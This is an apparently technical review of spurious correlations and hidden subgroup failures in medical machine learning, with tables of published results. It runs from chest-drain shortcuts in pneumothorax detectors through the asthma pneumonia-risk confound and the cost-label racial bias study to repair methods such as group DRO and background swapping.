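| Widest gap between lung and chest wall | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 203 (40%) | 69 (41%) |
| 1–2 cm | 162 (32%) | 46 (27%) |
| Over 2 cm | 142 (28%) | 55 (32%) |

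A network the researchers call Algorithm 1 had an AUC of 0.767 for collapses treated with a drain and 0.601 for those without one. That gap is almost as large as the one Oakden-Rayner's team found, and size can't explain it, because the untreated collapses were no smaller than the treated ones. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* likewise reports that CheXNet did poorly on untreated collapses of every size.

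Drains were present in 74.9% of these cases and 12.7% of the controls. A rule based only on whether a drain was present would therefore have an AUC of about 0.81, higher than Algorithm 1's overall 0.726 and CheXNet's 0.778. It would be useless for its main purpose, finding patients who need a drain.

These comparisons still use different patients. Someone with a drain but no visible collapse may have other lung problems that cause a false alarm, and image quality may vary with how ill the patient is. Digitally adding or erasing drains, as DeGrave and colleagues did with laterality markers, would show how much of the effect comes from the drain itself.

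Rueckel's team also tested a network, Algorithm 2, whose training included an outline of every pneumothorax. Its AUC was 0.892 with a drain and 0.831 without, a gap of about 6 points, compared with about 17 for Algorithm 1. The outlines may have helped the network focus on the right part of the image. But the study doesn't isolate their effect, because Algorithm 1 was also trained with outlines for 47% of its positive cases, and Algorithm 2's training images came from more hospitals, including a few images from the test hospital.

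### Audits of commercial products

CheXNet is a research model, and its training labels don't include drains. Annalise CXR, a commercial product, was trained on X-rays labelled for 124 findings, including drains. Seah, Tang and colleagues tested it on 2,557 chest X-ray studies from Australia and the United States in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021). This was the company's own audit, with Oakden-Rayner as a co-author.

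Three thoracic radiologists labelled each case, with access to the patient's other scans. The product's AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, a dangerous form that pushes the heart and windpipe to one side. The researchers also measured the AUC separately for patients without a drain, patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients who were not upright. They decided beforehand that a fall in AUC of more than 0.05 would matter clinically, and they ruled out a fall that large in every subgroup.

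This is good evidence that the product could detect a pneumothorax when no drain was present. Neither the patients with a pneumothorax nor the controls in that subgroup had drains, so a model that relied only on drains would have scored 0.5. Still, the subgroup contained only 65 cases of simple pneumothorax. Seah's team also compared the subgroup with the whole test set, which included the same patients, and this overlap dilutes any difference between cases with and without drains.

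Seah's team didn't compare untreated cases with controls who had drains, the comparison on which CheXNet did badly, so the results don't show whether a drain makes the product report a pneumothorax that isn't there. No patient was in both the training and test sets, but both sets came from the same population, so the results might not hold at a new hospital that uses drains differently.

The researchers credit the detailed training labels for the even performance. They note that the AUC fell most for patients who weren't upright, the only one of the four subgroups that the training labels didn't cover. But they acknowledge that a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is lying down, so the larger drop is weak evidence that the labels helped. Retraining the same network without the drain label would be a better test.

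Drain labels can also help pick out the patients who most need attention. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of missed pneumothorax on chest x-rays*, combined a pneumothorax detector with a drain detector so that their system could flag a suspected pneumothorax only when it detected no drain.

Later versions of commercial products still had trouble detecting small pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs). Healio (2023), a medical news site, describes a study in which Plesner and colleagues tested four products, including a newer one from Annalise, on X-rays from 2,040 adults. The products detected 63% to 90% of pneumothorax cases. Sensitivity ranged from 9% to 94% for small pneumothoraces and small amounts of fluid around the lungs, compared with 81% to 100% for larger findings. Small findings can therefore form a subclass with poor performance even when drains are not the cause.

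### Recorded patient groups

Hospitals rarely keep machine-readable records of whether an X-ray shows a drain, but they usually record the patient's age and sex. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used records like these to audit classifiers trained on large public collections of chest X-rays. They counted an underdiagnosis when a classifier output "no finding" for a patient whose label indicated disease. The underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

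A patient with a missed disease may wait longer for treatment, so these differences matter whatever their cause. But they don't show that the classifiers are worse at recognizing disease in images from some groups. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* that label errors and differences between the patient groups could produce similar gaps.

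#### Label errors

Most labels in these collections come from programs that read radiologists' reports. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of ill patients and correctly clears 80% of healthy ones, in both of two groups. In one group the labels are perfect. In the other, a fifth of the patients labelled ill are in fact healthy. The measured underdiagnosis rate in the second group is then

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 24%

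compared with 10% in the first, although the classifier is equally good in both. Most of the supposed misses are healthy people whom it classified correctly.

Errors in the other direction distort the AUC. In an invented set of bone X-rays, 100 show joint disease and 200 are normal, but 40 of the diseased joints are labelled "normal", as happens in MURA. A perfect model would rank every diseased joint above every normal one, but its AUC against these labels would be only 0.92, because 40 of the 240 images labelled "normal" show disease and would score high. Such mislabelling can explain some of the low AUC for degenerative disease, though probably not all of it.

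#### Disease rates

A difference in disease rates can produce a gap between groups without any label errors. Suppose half the patients in group A are ill and a fifth of those in group B are. In both groups, the evidence in the image follows a normal distribution whose mean is two standard deviations higher for ill patients. The classifier can tell the groups apart, and it chooses the more probable answer for each patient.

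| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 50% | 20% |
| Ill patients missed | 16% | 38% |
| False alarms among healthy patients | 16% | 5% |
| AUC within the group | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The images are equally informative in both groups, but the classifier requires stronger evidence to report disease in group B. Group membership plays the same role here as the background did in the earlier bird example. The stricter requirement reduces total errors but more than doubles the share of ill patients missed in group B. A lower threshold for group B would equalize the miss rates but cause more false alarms.

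Reporting each group's false alarm rate and AUC, as in the table, helps to distinguish this from a classifier that really is worse at reading group B's images. These metrics can't distinguish a worse classifier from worse labels, so doctors would also have to check a sample of labels from each group without seeing the model's output.

Groups can also differ in which findings they have. The mammography study *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* linked architectural distortion to missed abnormalities after adjusting for overlapping factors. It found no significant association between race and misses. Breast density affected false positives but not misses. A comparison by race alone could have mixed these effects. The finding applies to one type of image and one kind of model, and it doesn't contradict the results for chest X-rays.

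#### Demographic shortcuts at a second hospital

A classifier can use group membership in this way only if the image reveals it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, mainly with chest X-rays but also with images of eyes and skin. They measured how well each model's internal features predicted a patient's demographic group. Models whose features predicted group better tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups, as expected if the models used demographic shortcuts. This is a correlation across models, though, so the same training choices might have affected both the features and the gaps.

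Training methods that reduced the use of these shortcuts narrowed the gaps on data from the original source, but the model that was fairest there was often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to do better in new settings, so Yang and colleagues suggest choosing a model partly by how little of this information it encodes.

A change in disease rates alone would not make equal miss rates unequal. The miss rate counts only ill patients, so with a fixed model and threshold it doesn't depend on the number of healthy patients, provided the ill patients' images are of the same kind. If groups with equal miss rates at one hospital have unequal rates at a second, something else must differ, such as the scanners, the severity of disease or how the hospital labels its images. An audit at the first hospital can't measure these differences.

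### Searching for subclasses without records

Age and sex can also be the wrong categories to check. A model may perform about equally well for men and women but still fail on patients without drains. Several methods therefore search for subclasses using the images themselves.

#### GEORGE

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) developed Oakden-Rayner's clustering idea into a method called GEORGE. GEORGE trains a classifier in the ordinary way, clusters its features separately within each class, and treats the clusters as estimated subclasses. It then trains a new classifier to do well on whichever cluster it handles worst.

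On data with known subclasses, including Waterbirds, some clusters contained a much higher proportion of the badly classified subclass than the data as a whole. The method could therefore find approximate minority groups without background labels. But it can only separate subclasses that differ in the network's features, so it is likely to miss those that the first classifier hardly represents, as k-means did with worn joints. The clusters are also unnamed, so someone still has to look through the images to work out what those in each cluster have in common.

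#### CAPRA

*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method that produces named groups. Its developers first choose the attributes to check, such as age band, sex or image quality. Separate models then estimate each attribute from the image. CAPRA corrects these estimates using a small set of cases with recorded attributes, so that an estimated probability of 70% is right about 70% of the time. It can then divide new images into groups without any records. For retinal photographs, recording attributes for 2% to 5% of the data was enough to get most of the benefit.

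The researchers compared CAPRA's groups with the true values of the attribute most closely linked to errors. They also tested ExMap, which clusters maps of the image regions that influenced the model, and a method that used the images alone. The table gives each method's agreement with the recorded attribute, with the performance gap between groups in brackets (in percentage points).

| | Retinal photographs | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
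|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded attribute | 100% (4.9) | 100% (33.4) | 100% (6.3) |
| CAPRA | 83.3% (19.0) | 81.7% (10.8) | 70.5% (22.5) |
| ExMap | 37.4% (36.3) | 27.8% (51.4) | 84.2% (63.1) |
| Images alone | 37.6% (38.6) | 29.1% (51.0) | 72.2% (81.3) |

CAPRA recovered the recorded groups much better than the other methods on retinal photographs and skin lesions. On chest X-rays, where the attribute was whether the beam entered from the front or the back, ExMap agreed with the records more often. Li and colleagues argue that agreement isn't enough and count CAPRA's smaller gap as an advantage, but an audit needs the estimate closest to the true gap. Compared with the gap between the recorded groups, CAPRA's was less than a third as large on skin lesions and more than three times as large on the other two datasets.

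CAPRA also shares the main weakness of schema completion, because it only examines attributes chosen beforehand. For the chest X-rays, these were sex, age band and two aspects of the view, so a model that failed on patients without drains could pass the audit. CAPRA is therefore better suited to handling missing records than to finding subclasses nobody has thought of.

#### Spectral analysis of chest X-rays

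Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, group images by their frequency content rather than by named attributes or the classifier's features. They work at AZmed, which makes software for reading X-rays. Their method applies a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies correspond to gradual shading and high frequencies to edges and grain. The method averages the strength of the waves at each frequency across all directions, which reduces each X-ray to a single curve, and then clusters images whose curves have similar shapes. An overall change in brightness barely affects the result, but a change in sharpness does, so the method may pick up some of the differences that Zhang and colleagues' detectives were built to find.

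Halimi and colleagues trained networks to detect three lung conditions in X-rays from Stanford and tested them on three other public collections. They compared their spectral clusters with random clusters that had the same sizes and balance of labels, because any division of a test set produces some variation in AUC by chance. The AUC varied more between the spectral clusters, sometimes nearly twice as much, so image texture was related to performance.

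Their most striking result was for fluid around the lungs in the NIH images. The AUC was 0.835 overall and between 0.824 and 0.863 in groups defined by age, sex or beam direction, but only 0.645 in the worst spectral group.

The group with an AUC of 0.645 is probably not a subclass in the usual sense. The researchers combined all clusters of fewer than ten images into one set of outliers, and they report the same AUC for that set. These images were apparently grouped only because each had an unusual curve, and they may have nothing else in common. Comparing the worst of many small groups with a few broad categories such as men and women also favours the new method.

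The outliers had a lower AUC than the whole test set in seven of the nine combinations of condition and outside collection, and a higher AUC in the other two, both in PadChest, a Spanish collection. On new images from Stanford, the outliers did about as well as the other clusters. An unusual curve is therefore a reason to check a network's output at a new hospital, but it doesn't reliably show that the output is wrong.

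The images in the worst groups had no obvious visual or demographic feature that explained the errors, so a hospital wouldn't know from the clusters whether to adjust a scanner, change the image processing or retrain the model. The method would probably also miss the chest drains, since a thin tube should hardly change a curve averaged over the whole X-ray.

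## Patient records used to allocate care

Treatment can leave traces in a model's input, such as a chest drain. It can also affect the label, since whether a patient survives depends partly on what doctors did. A model trained on these outcomes may underestimate the risk to patients who did well only because doctors treated them, which is dangerous if the model is meant to help decide who gets treatment.

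### Pneumonia triage

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide where to treat patients with pneumonia. Caruana (2017), who was one of them, wrote that the plan was to treat low-risk patients with antibiotics at home and admit high-risk patients to hospital.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adult pneumonia patients discharged from 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record had 46 items, such as age, a history of asthma, blood test results and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, of whom 11% died in hospital.

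Among the 30% of test patients with the lowest predicted risk, fewer than 1.5% died, whichever method the researchers used. The methods performed so similarly that showing a difference from logistic regression, the standard statistical method, would have taken about 450,000 patients on average.

But all these patients were in hospital, so the result shows that low-risk patients usually survived with hospital treatment. The triage decision depends on whether they would survive at home. The records also contained the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, some of which a doctor might not have known when deciding whether to admit the patient. Cooper and colleagues wrote that the predictions would need careful validation, preferably in randomised trials.

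One of the project's methods learned if-then rules that people could read. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one rule assigned pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors would expect the opposite. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate to below average. They add that patients with asthma have a much higher risk without hospital treatment.

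### How treatment can reverse a risk

If this explanation is right, asthma affects survival along two paths:

asthma → higher risk of death with the same care

asthma → intensive care → lower risk of death

The records show only the combined effect. In an invented example, 11% of patients without asthma die, all of them on an ordinary ward. Patients with asthma would have a 20% risk there, but 90% of them go to intensive care, where their risk is 5%. Their death rate in the records is then

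0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

A model that learns that patients with asthma have a low death rate is right about the records, and it would also pass an external test at any hospital that treats asthma the same way. But if doctors used the model to decide who could go home, they would withdraw the treatment that kept the death rate low, and the risk for patients with asthma would rise to 20% or more.

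This is confounding by treatment, although intensive care isn't strictly a confounder, because it affects the label but results from the asthma rather than causing it. The correlation between asthma and survival is statistically real, since asthma leads to intensive care, which improves survival. It is spurious only for deciding who needs that care.

Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many patients with asthma went to intensive care or how they fared there, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. The same pattern could arise if doctors admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, but sent home equally ill people without asthma. The hospital patients with asthma would then be less ill on average. Either way, the low death rate would partly reflect precautions that doctors already took because of asthma, so it would be a poor reason to stop taking them.

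*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used the project's second dataset, the records of 2,287 patients from five medical institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, including some treated at home. The models predicted whether a patient would die within 30 days, have a severe complication, or enter intensive care with respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. The researchers chose this broader outcome because admission decisions depend on more than the risk of death. It may also reduce the asthma problem, because it counts patients whom intensive care saves from respiratory failure as having had a bad outcome, though it still doesn't count those who go to intensive care only as a precaution.

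### A model that people can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 hospital records with a newer kind of model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It calculates

score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

where the score is the log-odds of death. Each function f depends on one item in the record or on a pair of items, so a doctor can see its whole contribution in a graph. The model had 56 of these terms, one for each of the 46 items and 10 for pairs.

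The readable model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that are harder to interpret. Readability therefore did not reduce accuracy on this dataset. The asthma problem does not show up in any of these AUCs, because the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and received the same kind of care.

The graph for asthma revealed the problem by showing that asthma lowered the score. Caruana and colleagues suggest either setting this term to zero or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not shift the predictions as a whole.

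Removing the asthma term may not be enough, though. In the invented example, a model trained on the records would lower the score by 0.58 for asthma, but it should raise the score by 0.70 for asthma patients on an ordinary ward. Setting the term to zero would increase these patients' predicted risk from 6.5% to 11%, still well below the true 20%. If the records don't show who received intensive care, the expert can't get the correct value from them and must find it elsewhere.

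Deleting asthma from the data and retraining has another drawback, because other items, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, could partly take its place. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an item can change the graphs for items correlated with it.

The graphs also showed patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The predicted risk jumped at about age 86, perhaps because doctors treated the oldest patients differently, though the jump could be an artefact of the model.

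Another graph showed no patients with a heart rate between 40 and 120, because the database recorded normal values as zero. It also recorded missing values as zero, as Cooper and colleagues explain in the 1997 paper, so some of the graphs are hard to interpret. For example, predicted risk was low when blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was zero. Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors didn't order the test for patients who looked healthy, but many of these patients may have been tested and had normal results.

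### Why the neural networks were not used

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues report that the networks' AUC was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on the 14,199 hospital patients, but on the other dataset the networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The researchers nevertheless judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

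Caruana and colleagues knew of ways to deal with asthma in a neural network, such as training it without patients who had asthma. They were mainly concerned that the network might have learned other dangerous rules that nobody had noticed. In their hypothetical example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home.

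The researchers inferred that the networks had learned the asthma rule because the rule-based system had learned it. They could test this directly by changing asthma from "no" to "yes" in patient records, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the predicted risk falls, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on X-rays. Researchers could repeat this test for each of the 46 items, but not for every combination.

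The networks were never used in a clinical trial, so the danger to patients with asthma remained hypothetical. The model in the next case was already in use.

### A score for extra care

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

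The researchers obtained scores and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at a large academic hospital. All the patients had insurance. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider whether they would benefit.

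At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. A count of conditions depends on what doctors have diagnosed, but test results showed a similar pattern. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. They also had more severe anaemia and kidney failure.

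To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated an algorithm without this gap. They replaced White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two candidates for a swap were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A real replacement would probably not raise the share that far. The simulation used the number of conditions patients actually had, which a real algorithm would have to predict. As described, the simulation also never added sicker White patients from below the threshold, although an algorithm that ranked everyone by health would select some of them.

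### Cost as a substitute for need

The algorithm was designed to find patients with complex health needs, but the label in its training data was each patient's total medical cost in the following year. It predicted this cost from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs, and did not use race as an input.

The predictions were well *calibrated* for cost across the two groups, meaning Black and White patients with the same score had about the same average cost. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

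The problem was that the relationship between cost and illness differed between Black and White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients. The difference was still $1,144 after the researchers accounted for which conditions the patients had. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

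Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons. Poverty can make it hard to get care even with insurance, for instance because of transport, work or child care. Discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system can also reduce the care that Black patients receive. The study doesn't measure how much each contributes.

Black patients in the sample had higher average costs than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. But the gap in costs was smaller than the gap in illness would suggest.

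Predicting cost more accurately would not help, as an invented example shows. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of spending for a White patient and $2,400 for a Black patient. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would then each cost $12,000, and an algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would give them the same score. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't prevent this, because the previous year's claims already reflect Black patients' lower use of care.

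### Changing only the label

To test whether the label caused the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own that differed only in their label. They trained on two-thirds of the data, tested on the rest, and again left out race. The first model predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year.

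The table describes the test patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's predicted risk. It gives their share of all costs and active conditions in the test data, and the percentage who were Black.

| Label in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
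| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differed only in their labels, so the choice of label must explain why the Black share almost doubled, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The model trained on a health label was worse at finding the patients with the highest total costs, but almost as good at finding those with high avoidable costs. Care-management programmes mainly work by preventing the emergencies that cause avoidable costs.

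The number of active conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. Doctors can only record a condition in patients they see, so if Black patients see doctors less often, this label may still understate how ill they are.

Comparing the selected group with the whole population would not have revealed the problem, because Black patients were underrepresented only relative to how ill they were. They made up 11.9% of the sample and a larger share of the patients selected, even by the model trained on total costs.

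#### Doctors and the manufacturer

The doctors who decided which patients to enrol did little to correct the scores. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between these two figures was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from among those with similar scores would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

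The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company had no obvious interest in finding a fault in its own product, and its data extended the result well beyond one hospital.

The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, keeping the rest of the method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. When the paper appeared, they were working on better health labels, which they hoped to include in a future version of the algorithm.

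### Treatment, labels and spurious correlation

The asthma rule resembles the shortcuts in earlier sections. Asthma is correlated with survival under one pattern of treatment, but the correlation would disappear under another. Patients with asthma who don't receive intensive care resemble a minority group because they are rare in the records and the rule is wrong about them. If researchers could identify enough of these patients, the model's error rate on them would reveal the problem.

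The care-management score was faulty because it used cost as a measure of need. Comparing its accuracy between Black and White patients would have missed this fault, because it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. For the same reason, a training method designed to improve accuracy for the group with the least accurate predictions would have had almost nothing to improve.

Spurious correlation is still part of the explanation, because the inputs include past costs. High spending usually indicates illness, but less reliably in people who have difficulty getting care. Past cost is therefore a spurious feature for predicting need, though it is a core feature for predicting future cost. But the manufacturer removed most of the gap by changing the label while keeping past costs as inputs, so the inputs can't have been the main problem.

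The pneumonia models also had an imperfect label, since death in hospital is only a substitute for the risk of death at home. No other column in the database could have fixed this, because the database contained no patients treated at home. Obermeyer and colleagues, by contrast, had diagnoses and test results that they could use to check the score and train a better one.

Caruana argues in his slides that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it, even if its AUC on test data is 0.95. An expert who read the pneumonia model could notice the asthma rule because it contradicts medical knowledge. A readable version of the care-management score might look sensible, since past costs and serious diagnoses predict higher spending. An expert would be more likely to find its fault by checking what the label measures and comparing the scores with patients'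 health.

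## Repairs as evidence about the cause

Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the label a model was trained to predict, and so traced a gap between groups of patients to the choice of label. Repairs to image classifiers can provide the same kind of test. If a method removes one supposed cause of the errors in a minority group and most of the errors disappear, the result supports that explanation. The support is weaker if the method also changed other things, and many repairs also lengthen training, vary the images or give more weight to rare cases.

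### Group DRO

One supposed cause is the average in ordinary training, which lets a model neglect small groups. Sagawa and colleagues' alternative is group distributionally robust optimisation, or *group DRO*. It looks for the model weights θ that make the highest group loss as low as possible:

minimise, over θ, the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₘ(θ)

L₁(θ) is the average loss in the first group, and so on. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 in the majority groups and 2 in the minority groups, which make up 5% of the images, while another has a loss of 0.25 in every group. The average losses are 0.195 and 0.25, so ordinary training would select the first model. The highest group losses are 2 and 0.25, so group DRO would select the second. To use group DRO, developers need to know the group of every training image.

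The new objective isn't enough by itself. Delzer and Bender explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a large network can memorise the minority images, which brings even the largest group loss close to zero while the network still relies on the background. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong regularisation or stopped training early, so a model relying on the background would still have a high loss on the minority images. Regularisation isn't enough by itself either, since with ordinary training, a stronger penalty on large weights greatly reduced their models' worst-group accuracy.

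They also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. If C = 1, this adds 0.13 for the 56 water birds on land and 0.02 for the 3,498 land birds on land. Training can't reduce these amounts, so they only shift weight towards small groups, where a low training loss is a less reliable sign of success on new images.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results on Waterbirds in which group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% with ordinary training to 90.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 92.7%. The 56 images of water birds on land were therefore enough for a network to do well on that group, and the forest can't have hidden most of the birds. But group DRO also gives rare cases more weight, so its success doesn't show whether ordinary training failed because the network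 relied on the background or because it neglected a small group.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) proposed a smaller change, *deep feature reweighting*. Developers train a network in the ordinary way, then refit only its last layer on a set of images with equal numbers from every group, preferably images not used in the first training. According to Delzer and Bender, Kirichenko's team got results similar to group DRO's with a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data.

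Garg and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 92.1% for this method on Waterbirds. Refitting the last layer doesn't change the embedding, so the embedding must already have contained enough information to classify most birds on either background. In Park and colleagues' terms, the new weights make the score respond more to the bird (a higher K) or less to the background (a lower S).

If refitting the last layer fixes a network's failures, that suggests the network had represented the core feature but used it too little. It doesn't show that the network learned the feature from the biased data, because networks for Waterbirds usually start with weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR problem, where the core component is barely present after training, refitting the last layer would probably achieve little.

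Yazdan Parast and colleagues start from the same premise but don't need group labels. Their method picks the validation images with the highest loss in each class. It then adjusts the embeddings of a small training set until a last layer fitted to them does better on those images.

### Replacing the background

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both need images in which the background is misleading. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, describe AutoBackSwap, which creates such images in three steps:

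1. A network learns to separate birds from backgrounds, using 287 images on which people have marked the squares of a 16-by-16 grid that contain the bird.
2. The system cuts the bird out of every training image and fills the hole with an image generator.
3. During training, it resizes, rotates and shifts each bird and pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class.

In the AutoBackSwap experiments, ordinary training on the full Waterbirds training set reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%, and AutoBackSwap scored above 92%. With all the minority images removed from the training data, ordinary training fell to 33.4%, but AutoBackSwap still reached 92.2%. Once the background no longer predicted the label, a network could therefore learn nearly everything it needed to recognise water birds on land from pictures of water birds on water.

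This is good evidence that the correlation caused most of the errors, though AutoBackSwap also varies the birds' size and position. Pasting the altered birds onto backgrounds from their own class would show how much that variation contributes. The method may also have an advantage on Waterbirds, because the test images in that dataset are pasted birds too.

The realism of the new backgrounds seems to matter little. Filling the holes with each image's average colour instead of a generated background lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. Leaving some of the old background around the bird did little harm, but cutting off parts of the bird did a lot of harm.

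On six tasks with artificial pictures of dogs, the change in worst-group accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 38 points. On the hardest task, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to only 64.3%, so either the dogs were imperfectly separated from the background or something besides the background caused many of the errors.

AutoBackSwap assumes that the spurious feature is in the background and that the object determines the label. It therefore can't remove a cue that is part of the object or covers the whole image. A chest drain crosses the area a radiologist needs to see, and a scanner's contrast affects the lungs as much as the border. Cutting out the lungs and pasting them onto another background would keep both cues.

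Roder and Schweighofer also tried a repair that needs no training. They instructed QWEN3-VL-Thinking, a vision-language model, to ignore the background, and it reached 70.6% in the worst group. It did considerably worse without the instruction.

### Five repairs with very little data

Delzer and Bender compared five repairs on small datasets with strong spurious correlations:

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
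|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Is an ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

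The researchers made two versions of each of the first four datasets, with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the label in 98% of each class, which leaves two minority groups with eight training images and two validation images each. In the asymmetric version, the feature is evenly split in one class, so only the other class has such a minority group. Follicles has 1,507 images and a correlation that the researchers did not create or strengthen.

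For each dataset, they trained a ResNet-18 from random weights and then applied the repairs. Besides group DRO and last-layer retraining, they tested three methods that use explanations of the model:

- *P-ClArC* finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the spurious feature, for instance by comparing images of the same class with and without it. It then removes that component from every image's features.
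- *RR-ClArC* finds the same direction but retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
- *Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD) alters each image until the model changes its answer. A teacher, ideally a human expert, checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The methods that need group labels had the true labels. The last row is not in Delzer and Bender's paper.

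| Dataset | Ordinary training | CFKD | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | P-ClArC | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 58.8 | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
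| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 60.5 |
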